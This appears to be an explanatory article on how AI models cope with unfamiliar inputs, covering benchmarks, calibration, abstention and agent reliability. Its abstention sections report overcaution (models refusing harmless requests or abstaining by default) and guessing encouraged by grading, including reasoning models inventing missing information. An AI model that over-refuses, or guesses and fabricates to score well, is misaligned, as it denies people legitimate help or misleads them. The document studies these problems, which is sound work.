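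An input can look ordinary to a person but be anomalous to a model. Developers often build the tokeniser's fixed list of tokens from one body of text and train the model on another. If a token is common in the first but almost absent from the second, its numerical representation stays close to its random starting values, and the model hardly learns what it means. The Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" had its own token in OpenAI's early models, and some versions of GPT-3 couldn't repeat the name when asked.

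In other cases the text is well formed but its content is wrong. A passenger might ask why the airline cancelled a flight that is in fact on time. Most questions in the training text rest on true premises, so explaining the cancellation is a more typical reply than correcting the passenger. Irrelevant material can also lead a model to make mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which irrelevant context distracted language models, and adding irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems lowered their scores.

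Telling whether a seemingly contradictory record is wrong requires knowledge of the subject. A return flight that leaves before the outbound one is almost certainly a mistake, but a flight that lands before it takes off, in local time, may be correct. A plane that leaves Tokyo on Monday evening reaches Los Angeles on Monday morning. A simple rule comparing the two times would reject valid bookings. A language model that accounts for time zones could do better, but only if it compares the dates, and it may not do so when a passenger has only asked to add a suitcase.

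Making the system suspicious of anything unusual would be a mistake, because when anomalies are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose a filter catches every anomaly and wrongly flags only 1% of normal requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is anomalous, the filter raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. Safety training already causes a similar problem. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran *aiXamine*, a set of 46 tests, on more than 120 language models and report that a model can score 99.3 for safety alignment while refusing one in three harmless requests. Some of their test questions use figurative language or words with a second, more alarming meaning.

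Models can also fail on pictures that break familiar patterns. If someone edits a photograph of a dog to add a fifth leg and asks how many legs it has, a model may answer four, because nearly every dog in its training data had four. Four is the right answer for an ordinary dog, so a tester needs an altered picture to find out whether the model is counting the legs or repeating the usual number.

### How can testers tell that something is new?

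A tester can't establish that an input is out-of-distribution without knowing what the training data contained. Most leading developers keep their data secret. Even when the data are public, a search for exact matches misses paraphrases, translations and close analogues.

It was easier to tell whether an input was new for older image classifiers, which sorted pictures into a fixed list of categories. If the list contained only cats and dogs, a horse was new. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench*, a benchmark for models that read both images and text, that this approach fails for these models because they learn from open-ended data, so nobody can list the categories they know. Testing with extremely rare objects doesn't solve the problem either, because testers can't verify that the model never saw them, and users may never ask about them.

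Testers have several ways round this, each with a weakness.

| Method | Why the material should be new | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about events after training | The answer didn't exist when the training data ended | New events often resemble old ones, and the test expires when developers train the next model |
| Generated variants of old problems | Names, numbers or clauses differ from the published version | The underlying method may be familiar |
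| Restyled text | The style is unusual for the task | The style may be common elsewhere in the training data |
| Invented rules or games | Nobody had written them down before | They stop being new once published |
| Altered or selected images | The picture departs from the usual pattern | The picture may also be harder to see |

Deniz and colleagues rewrite passages from a standard test of whether a text is positive or negative in other styles, including Shakespeare's. This method works on any model that the tester can send messages to. But every large language model's training data includes a good deal of Shakespeare, so the test measures the effect of an unusual combination of style and task more than that of new content.

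### Ordinary objects in unusual settings

Lin and colleagues selected existing images instead of making new ones. They define an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an abnormal form. Captions in training data mostly describe the main subject in its normal form, so a model should have learned less about unrelated objects and abnormal forms.

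To find such objects automatically, they used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a description fits a picture. The score stands in for *pointwise mutual information*, which for a picture x and a description c is

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ].

This is positive when the two occur together more often than by chance. Lin and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained scoring model and a given picture, a higher score means higher mutual information. They flagged an object if its score fell below 0.05 or if a wrong label outscored the right one. They put objects flagged with both models in a hard set and objects flagged with only one in an easier set. People then checked samples of the results.

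The photographs came from four public collections, two of them made for research on self-driving cars. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them in the hard set. Each object appears in two questions, one asking whether it is in the picture and the other whether it is absent, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The table gives accuracy for seven of the ten models and includes a comparison set of picture-and-object pairs that neither scoring model flagged.

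| Model | Unflagged (%) | Flagged by one (%) | Flagged by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

Guessing scores 50%, so GPT-4o's margin over chance shrank from 42 points to 15. Many of the errors were missed objects. When the right answer was yes, GPT-4o gave it 96% of the time in the comparison set and 71% in the hard set, while LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell from 84% to 41%. Lin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must not miss pedestrians or traffic signs.

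Counting was difficult even in the comparison set, where GPT-4o gave the right number 48% of the time, compared with 36% in the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard yes-or-no questions by 10 points but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the unflagged ones by 14 points.

It is less clear how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. For open-weight models, Lin and colleagues estimated the overlap between the flagged material and the training data, and found it negligible for 49 of 50 models. For commercial models, whose training data are secret, their evidence is that accuracy fell by a similar amount. But accuracy would also fall if the pictures were simply hard to read, and their definition covers objects for which the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous, such as a half-hidden cup at the edge of a street scene.

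The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers selected the questions. They tried using one to four scoring models and settled on two, which gave most of the tested models their lowest scores. With three or four, scores generally recovered somewhat. Most of the tested models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can see. They are better evidence that a model can score above 90% on a broad sample of photographs and not much better than chance on a large group of common objects within the same collections.

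### Rules with exceptions to the exceptions

Testing a model on invented rules removes most of the doubt about whether it has already seen them. Simpson and colleagues tested models on invented rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C overrides B", which is common in legislation and insurance. They gave each model the full text of the rules and an applicant's details as labelled values, and asked whether the applicant was eligible.

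Their 225 scenarios cover four subjects. Two are real requirements for British citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and the English language (43). Another 68 scenarios come from a fictional Spacecraft Crew Certification Act, which admits dolphins but excludes Vogons, an alien species from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The last 58 concern a construction-insurance policy the team wrote in the style of real London contracts.

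Under the fictional Act, crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), except on orbital missions (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case (D). An applicant therefore meets this requirement if

A or (B and not C) or D.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence meets the requirement because D applies, even though A fails for lack of a licence and B fails by a year. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. Simpson and colleagues think most of the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it also depended on age.

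In March 2026, the strongest models got every English-language scenario right. On the spacecraft scenarios, GPT-5.4 scored 68 out of 68, Sonnet 4.6 scored 62, Opus 4.6 scored 61 and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 51. The team then ran Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed. It was wrong all 70 times, so taking a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. In every error in these first tests, the model turned down someone who qualified.

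Prompting Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently cut these wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The team tried only one such prompt systematically, so a better one may exist.

When the team repeated the tests in April with the same prompt and model names, Opus 4.6 scored 67 on the spacecraft scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 fell to 60. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the insurance scenarios in March, now got all of them right, along with 16 new ones. Neither company had announced a new version. The team then tried 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 solved all 20 when told to use a low level of reasoning, and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 and Opus 4.7 solved 18. The three runs that missed any scenarios all failed on the same one, in which damage fell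 into a gap between two clauses and the policy didn't cover it.

These results call for caution, partly because the study comes from Aethis, a company that makes a rival system. In that system, a language model translates rules into formal logic and a conventional program applies them. It scored 100% throughout, but the answers counted as correct came from its own encoded rules. The team also wrote some of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. With only 20 scenarios in the final test, a score of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%.

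The study also can't separate novelty from complexity, because the fictional Act is both newer to the models and more deeply nested than the citizenship rules. Still, GPT-5.4, the best model of last spring, got a perfect score on the Act despite its unfamiliar content and three levels of exceptions, whereas Opus 4.6 made the same mistakes every time. An airline with complicated fare rules would do well to test each exception separately, and again after a model changes.

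### Detecting, characterising and adapting

The prompt contained everything the models needed to apply the fictional Act. Often, though, nobody can supply the rules in advance, and a system has to work out what it is dealing with. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Cohen, 2024) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal and co-authors for grading this ability. They study *open-world learning*, in which a system operates on the assumption that it will meet categories of things absent from its training.

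They distinguish three levels of open-world learning. A system with weak learning can detect that something unexpected has happened. With semi-strong learning it can also characterise the event, and with strong learning it can adapt to it in real time. Cohen's example is a self-driving car that meets a chicken in a city street. The car might detect an object that matches nothing it expects, characterise it as a small animal that moves erratically, and adapt by slowing down and leaving it room. Similarly, if a passenger asks the airline's assistant about a new kind of battery, the assistant might notice that the stored rules don't cover it, work out which properties matter for fire risk, and find and apply the current rule.

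Kejriwal and co-authors also propose that a team separate from the developers write the tests and keep them secret, much as medical trials keep participants from knowing who receives the drug. A developer who knows a benchmark tends to design for it, deliberately or not, which Kejriwal calls benchmark overfitting. Kejriwal also wants funding agencies to require research proposals to include plans for strengthening robustness.

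ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, comes fairly close to this. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. People can solve all the games. The foundation keeps some of them private.

Models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. A personal blog post by ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra, the largest version of GPT-6, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each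 game as logical rules in its own shorthand.

The highest scores depend on how the testers connect a model to the game. In the foundation's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup but made hardly any difference with the adapter.

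The gap has persisted in newer models. According to Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes most of GPT-5.6's poor result to the setup. The Decoder reports that the foundation replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. The standard score is better for comparing models, while a business that wants to know how its assistant would cope should test the whole system it plans to use.

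Memory can also make up for a weaker model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent from an open-weight Qwen model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tried short sequences of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for the foundation's competition, although it had not been trained on the test games. By contrast, several smaller commercial models still scored below 3% on ARC Prize's own list this autumn.

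In Kejriwal's terms, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can characterise and adapt. It hardly tests detection, because every game is new and a player can assume this from the start. By contrast, a passenger's question about an unusual battery arrives among thousands of routine ones, and nothing marks it as different. A model that could work out the right answer through careful exploration may never start exploring, because the question looks routine.

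### Can models go beyond their training?

A long-standing view holds that language models recombine patterns from their training data and fail when a task requires more than that. Simpson and colleagues hold a version of this view and cite several studies. In one, changing the names in arithmetic problems lowered models' scores, which shouldn't happen if the models were following the logic. In another, performance fell as tasks required more steps, even when a model could do each step separately. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, also did much worse on a disguised version of a familiar planning puzzle than on the original.

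Results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support this view for a while. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous" and contrasted it with the model's achievements in mathematics and programming. Scores rose to nearly 100% within two months, which showed that the low score was not a lasting limit.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence against the view. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These proofs were new, so they could not have been in the training data.

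The strong claim that models fail whenever a problem has no close precedent in their training is no longer tenable. The proofs may recombine known techniques, as do most human proofs, but if recombination can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then calling something recombination doesn't help us predict where a model will fail. The label is useful only if we can specify which combinations models can't produce.

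It is still plausible, as a narrower claim, that models do much better on new problems when something can check their answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, so they are not repeating the older argument that progress is about to stop. Marcus (2026) comes to a similar view from a more sceptical starting point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and was impressed that Astra builds them. But Marcus thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

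There is a simple reason why checking helps so much. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Without a checker, someone has to pick one of the 500 answers, and a random pick is right 1% of the time. With a checker, the same ability makes success almost certain. Checkable tasks also have an advantage in training, because developers can automatically reward large numbers of correct answers.

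ARC-AGI-3 is an intermediate case. Its games don't state their goals, so they are more open-ended than a mathematical conjecture, but players find out at once when they complete a level. Few real tasks provide feedback that quickly. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it is aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

Part of the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may come from measurement, since progress on open-ended tasks is harder to score and so easier to overlook. But the gap matters for rare inputs even if models are improving at both, because a passenger with an odd request usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right. The airline can narrow the gap by making more of the work checkable. For example, a program can recalculate an unusual refund from the fare rules before the airline pays it, though it can't confirm that the passenger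 wanted a refund.

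## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

When no program can check an answer, developers have to rely partly on the model's own estimate of whether it is right. Suppose the airline's assistant has no good answer to the question about the new battery. If it detects this, it can pass the passenger to staff, which is a safe failure. Otherwise, the passenger gets a fluent wrong answer that looks just like the assistant's right ones. Self-assessment therefore matters most on unusual inputs, where developers have the fewest examples to test it on.

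### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and if the same holds for every other percentage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take this idea from the statistician A. P. Dawid. To measure how far a model falls short of it, testers usually sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and add up the gaps:

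calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|.

Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. If R is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and W that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

discrimination = P(R > W) + ½ P(R = W).

Researchers usually call this figure AUROC. It is 1 when the model has higher confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

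The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. The table compares three invented assistants, each of which gets 80 out of 100 requests right.

| Assistant | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
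|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 requests (80 right) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 95% on 80 requests (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| C | 99% on 80 requests (all right), 98% on the other 20 (all wrong) | 0.204 | 1 | 0.192 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help the airline decide which requests to send to staff. If staff can take 20 requests, choosing them by A's confidence is no better than choosing at random, and about 80% of the remaining answers will be right. With B, 95% of the remaining answers will be right, and with C all of them will be, even though C has the worst Brier score. A developer who has seen enough results can also easily correct C's confidence by relabelling 98% as 0%, but no relabelling would help A.

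### Four signals of uncertainty

The easiest signal to obtain is *stated confidence*. The developer asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a percentage. This works with any model that accepts text, but the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its answer, so the percentage may have little to do with its actual error rate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites several studies that found stated confidence to be of limited use, and one that improved it with further training.

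*Token probabilities* come from the calculation that produces the answer. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as the confidence. Longer answers are harder to assess because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same fact. "The limit is 23 kilograms" and "You can bring 23 kg" may each have a low probability even when the model assigns almost no probability to any other limit.

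Token probabilities tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that if the probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the model's training score, so training tends to remove the error. Later stages, together called post-training, reward things other than predicting text. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and worse calibration afterwards.

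Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that has only been pretrained must get some arbitrary facts wrong. They tie the error rate to facts that appear only once in the training data, because the number of these facts indicates how many are missing altogether. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. We should therefore expect errors about rare facts, which makes a good warning signal very useful.

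*Agreement between repeated samples* can give such a warning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing any two of them would have exposed the guess. With longer answers, a tester first has to work out which ones agree. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups the samples by meaning and then calculates

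semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g),

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. If eight samples out of ten give a baggage limit of 23 kilograms, in whatever words, and two give 20, the entropy is 0.50. It is 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. And when a model consistently makes the same mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the eligibility scenarios, its answers agree, so it looks certain.

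The fourth signal is the model's *internal activity*. Each layer of the network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A tester with access to the model's internals can collect hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal activity of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that the models fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the written steps, where models expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer.

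### Do the signals survive a change in the inputs?

A signal that works on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested this in November with two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. Running the programs showed which verdicts were right. The verdicts were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on working programs and on faulty ones) of 57% to 74%.

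The team trained probes on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on different problems in another, such as Java. They used an ordinary probe and one that reads only a small slice of the hidden state. To find the slice, they copied parts of the hidden state from one run of the model into another and looked for the part that transferred the verdict. The table shows discrimination in the training language and then in a new one. "Token probability" is the probability of the verdict in the first two columns and of "yes" in the last two.

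| Signal | Is the verdict right? Qwen | Is the verdict right? gpt-oss | Does the program work? Qwen | Does the program work? gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| Probe on the slice | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

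Token probability scored almost as well in the unfamiliar language as in the familiar one, but for gpt-oss's verdicts it was close to chance in both. The ordinary probe did much better than token probability in the familiar language, but its score fell by 0.09 to 0.17 in the unfamiliar one. Reading only the slice significantly beat every method that didn't use such a slice on Qwen's verdicts, but it had no such advantage with gpt-oss or in predicting whether programs worked.

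Changing the type of task reduced discrimination more than changing the language did. When the team trained the probes on competition puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, discrimination for Qwen's verdicts fell from 0.70 to 0.48 with the ordinary probe and from 0.74 to 0.49 with the slice, both slightly worse than chance. Predictions of whether a program worked transferred better.

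The study also tested agreement using EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several programs for the same problem. EigenScore needs no training on marked answers, so it doesn't rely on training data that a shift could make unrepresentative. Its discrimination was also poor, ranging from 0.50 to 0.66 and often near chance. The study didn't test semantic entropy or confidence stated in words.

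These signals reflect, in large part, how difficult the problem is. A probe applied to the problem alone, before Qwen wrote any code, ranked the programs as well as one applied to the finished code (0.891 against 0.886). Among programs for the same problem in a new language, discrimination was only 0.58 to 0.64. A similar probe might help the airline decide which requests to send to staff, but it would be poor at choosing between two draft replies.

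These results come from two fairly small models that had to judge without reasoning first. Allowing gpt-oss to reason raised the discrimination of its "yes" probability from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of programs, but used about 1,100 extra tokens per program. Discrimination depends only on ranking, so a signal could keep the same discrimination score in a new language while its percentages became badly miscalibrated.

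### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a signal such as token probability to produce a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%.

To use it, the airline could take 99 past requests with known answers, record the probability the model gave each right answer, and use the tenth-lowest as a cut-off. For a new request, the set includes every answer with at least that probability. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the set. When the set contains several answers, the assistant can ask a question or call in staff.

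The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets, but it depends on the old and new requests being interchangeable. Suppose the airline lowers its baggage limit overnight from 23 kilograms to 20. If the model still gives 23 a probability of 95% and 20 only 2%, the set will leave out the right answer nearly every time. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024, cited by Kirichenko and colleagues) use conformal methods to decide when a model should abstain, and their guarantee needs the same assumption.

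Rare inputs are a problem even without a shift, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all requests. Questions about batteries are so rare that the sets could miss the right answer to every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The airline could set a separate cut-off for battery questions, but only after collecting enough of them.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers grade them in a way that rewards it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may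 still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, and the guess with a 20% chance now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few special tests for false statements can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Testers could also vary the threshold and check whether a model becomes more selective as it rises.

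The arithmetic is sound, but the causal claim is less certain. Developers can penalise errors in their own training however public benchmarks are graded, and the paper includes no experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on a model. The best support comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its post-training. Abstention generally improved over the first two stages, except on questions that lacked necessary context. It fell after the third stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify. The incentive argument predicts this fall, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

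### How often do models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out necessary information. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. A response counts as abstention if it points out the problem or expresses uncertainty, even if it also answers part of the question.

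Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and hardly ever on a medical set. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally didn't improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain when they should, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. The scores are approximate, since the AI judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

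Later studies found similar effects of reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39% of the time. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, the average abstention rate was only 2.6%. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on news questions from 2023, within their training period, and from August to December 2025, after it. A model that recognised the limits of its training would answer the first group and decline the second. Ordinary models declined 25% of the later questions, compared with 17% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning and 8% for models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

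Models trained on written examples of reasoning declined 77% of the later questions and 74% of the earlier ones. They answered almost none of the earlier ones correctly, so they were refusing by default. The models in this June study had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and even the ordinary ones gave exactly the expected answer to only about 6% of the 2023 questions, so a refusal may often have been reasonable in either group.

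*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the most recent results for current commercial models. It tested factual recall by asking models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without access to search. The prompt stated that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time.

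Scores have risen greatly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped many of the easier questions in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and abstain or give a partial answer on about 9%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with about half for Claude 4.1 Opus. The questions have changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the higher score seems to come mainly from broader factual knowledge rather than a better ability to recognise gaps in it.

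Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious. When it fails to give the right answer at its medium reasoning setting, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. This measure means little by itself, because a model can do well on it by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, in first place with 1%.

### The cost of refusing too often

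*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when they should. Eight models answered 194 questions from Arctic research, each in two forms. One form offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both forms three times.

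| Model | Abstained with the right answer available (%) | Abstained with it removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1 after correction for multiple tests. Abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the question had a right option. All eight models ran at high reasoning effort, so reasoning doesn't always suppress abstention.

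Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first form as false, which is too harsh. Abstaining is reasonable when a model can't identify the right option, even if that option is on the list, and such a model may not detect when the option is removed. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no expert reviewed them.

Astra's caution also meant that it gave fewer right answers. When the right answer was available, the published figures imply that Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time. Sol was right about 58% of the time and wrong about 42%. Under ordinary grading, with no penalty for wrong answers, Sol scores much higher. If each wrong answer loses one point, Astra scores about 31 points per hundred questions and Sol about 15. The two score the same when the penalty is about 0.6 points.

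A business can make the same calculation with its own costs. If a handover to staff costs H, a wrong answer costs W and a right answer costs nothing extra, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

1 − H/W.

Suppose a handover costs the airline €5. If a wrong refund costs €100, the assistant should be at least 95% sure before it pays one. If a mistake about seat selection costs €10, 50% is enough. A single threshold for all requests would be too lax for refunds or too strict for seats. The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated, so the airline should compare that confidence with how often the assistant is right on each type of request.

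Staff capacity also limits how often the assistant should abstain. If it abstained on its 20,000 daily requests as often as Astra did on the Arctic questions, staff would receive 12,600 of them, and passengers with urgent problems would wait behind people whose requests the assistant could have handled. Asking a clarifying question is sometimes cheaper than abstaining. If asking a passenger which of two bookings to cancel costs the equivalent of €0.50 and a wrong cancellation costs €100, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure.

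## How do AI agents cope when tools, data or events go wrong?

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The customer bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. An agent can cancel a booking or pay a refund itself, so its mistake can take effect before a person has seen it. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent.

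Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step has the same chance s of going right, and one wrong step ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 22-step task about 80% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. The ratio between those two lengths is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, for any value of s. So an agent that completes tasks of a certain length half the time should reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long. Real agents do better than this when they notice and correct their errors, and worse when an early error causes mistakes in later steps.

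### Twelve measures of reliability

A single accuracy figure does not show most of this, so Rabanser and colleagues measured each agent in twelve ways, grouped under their four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action |
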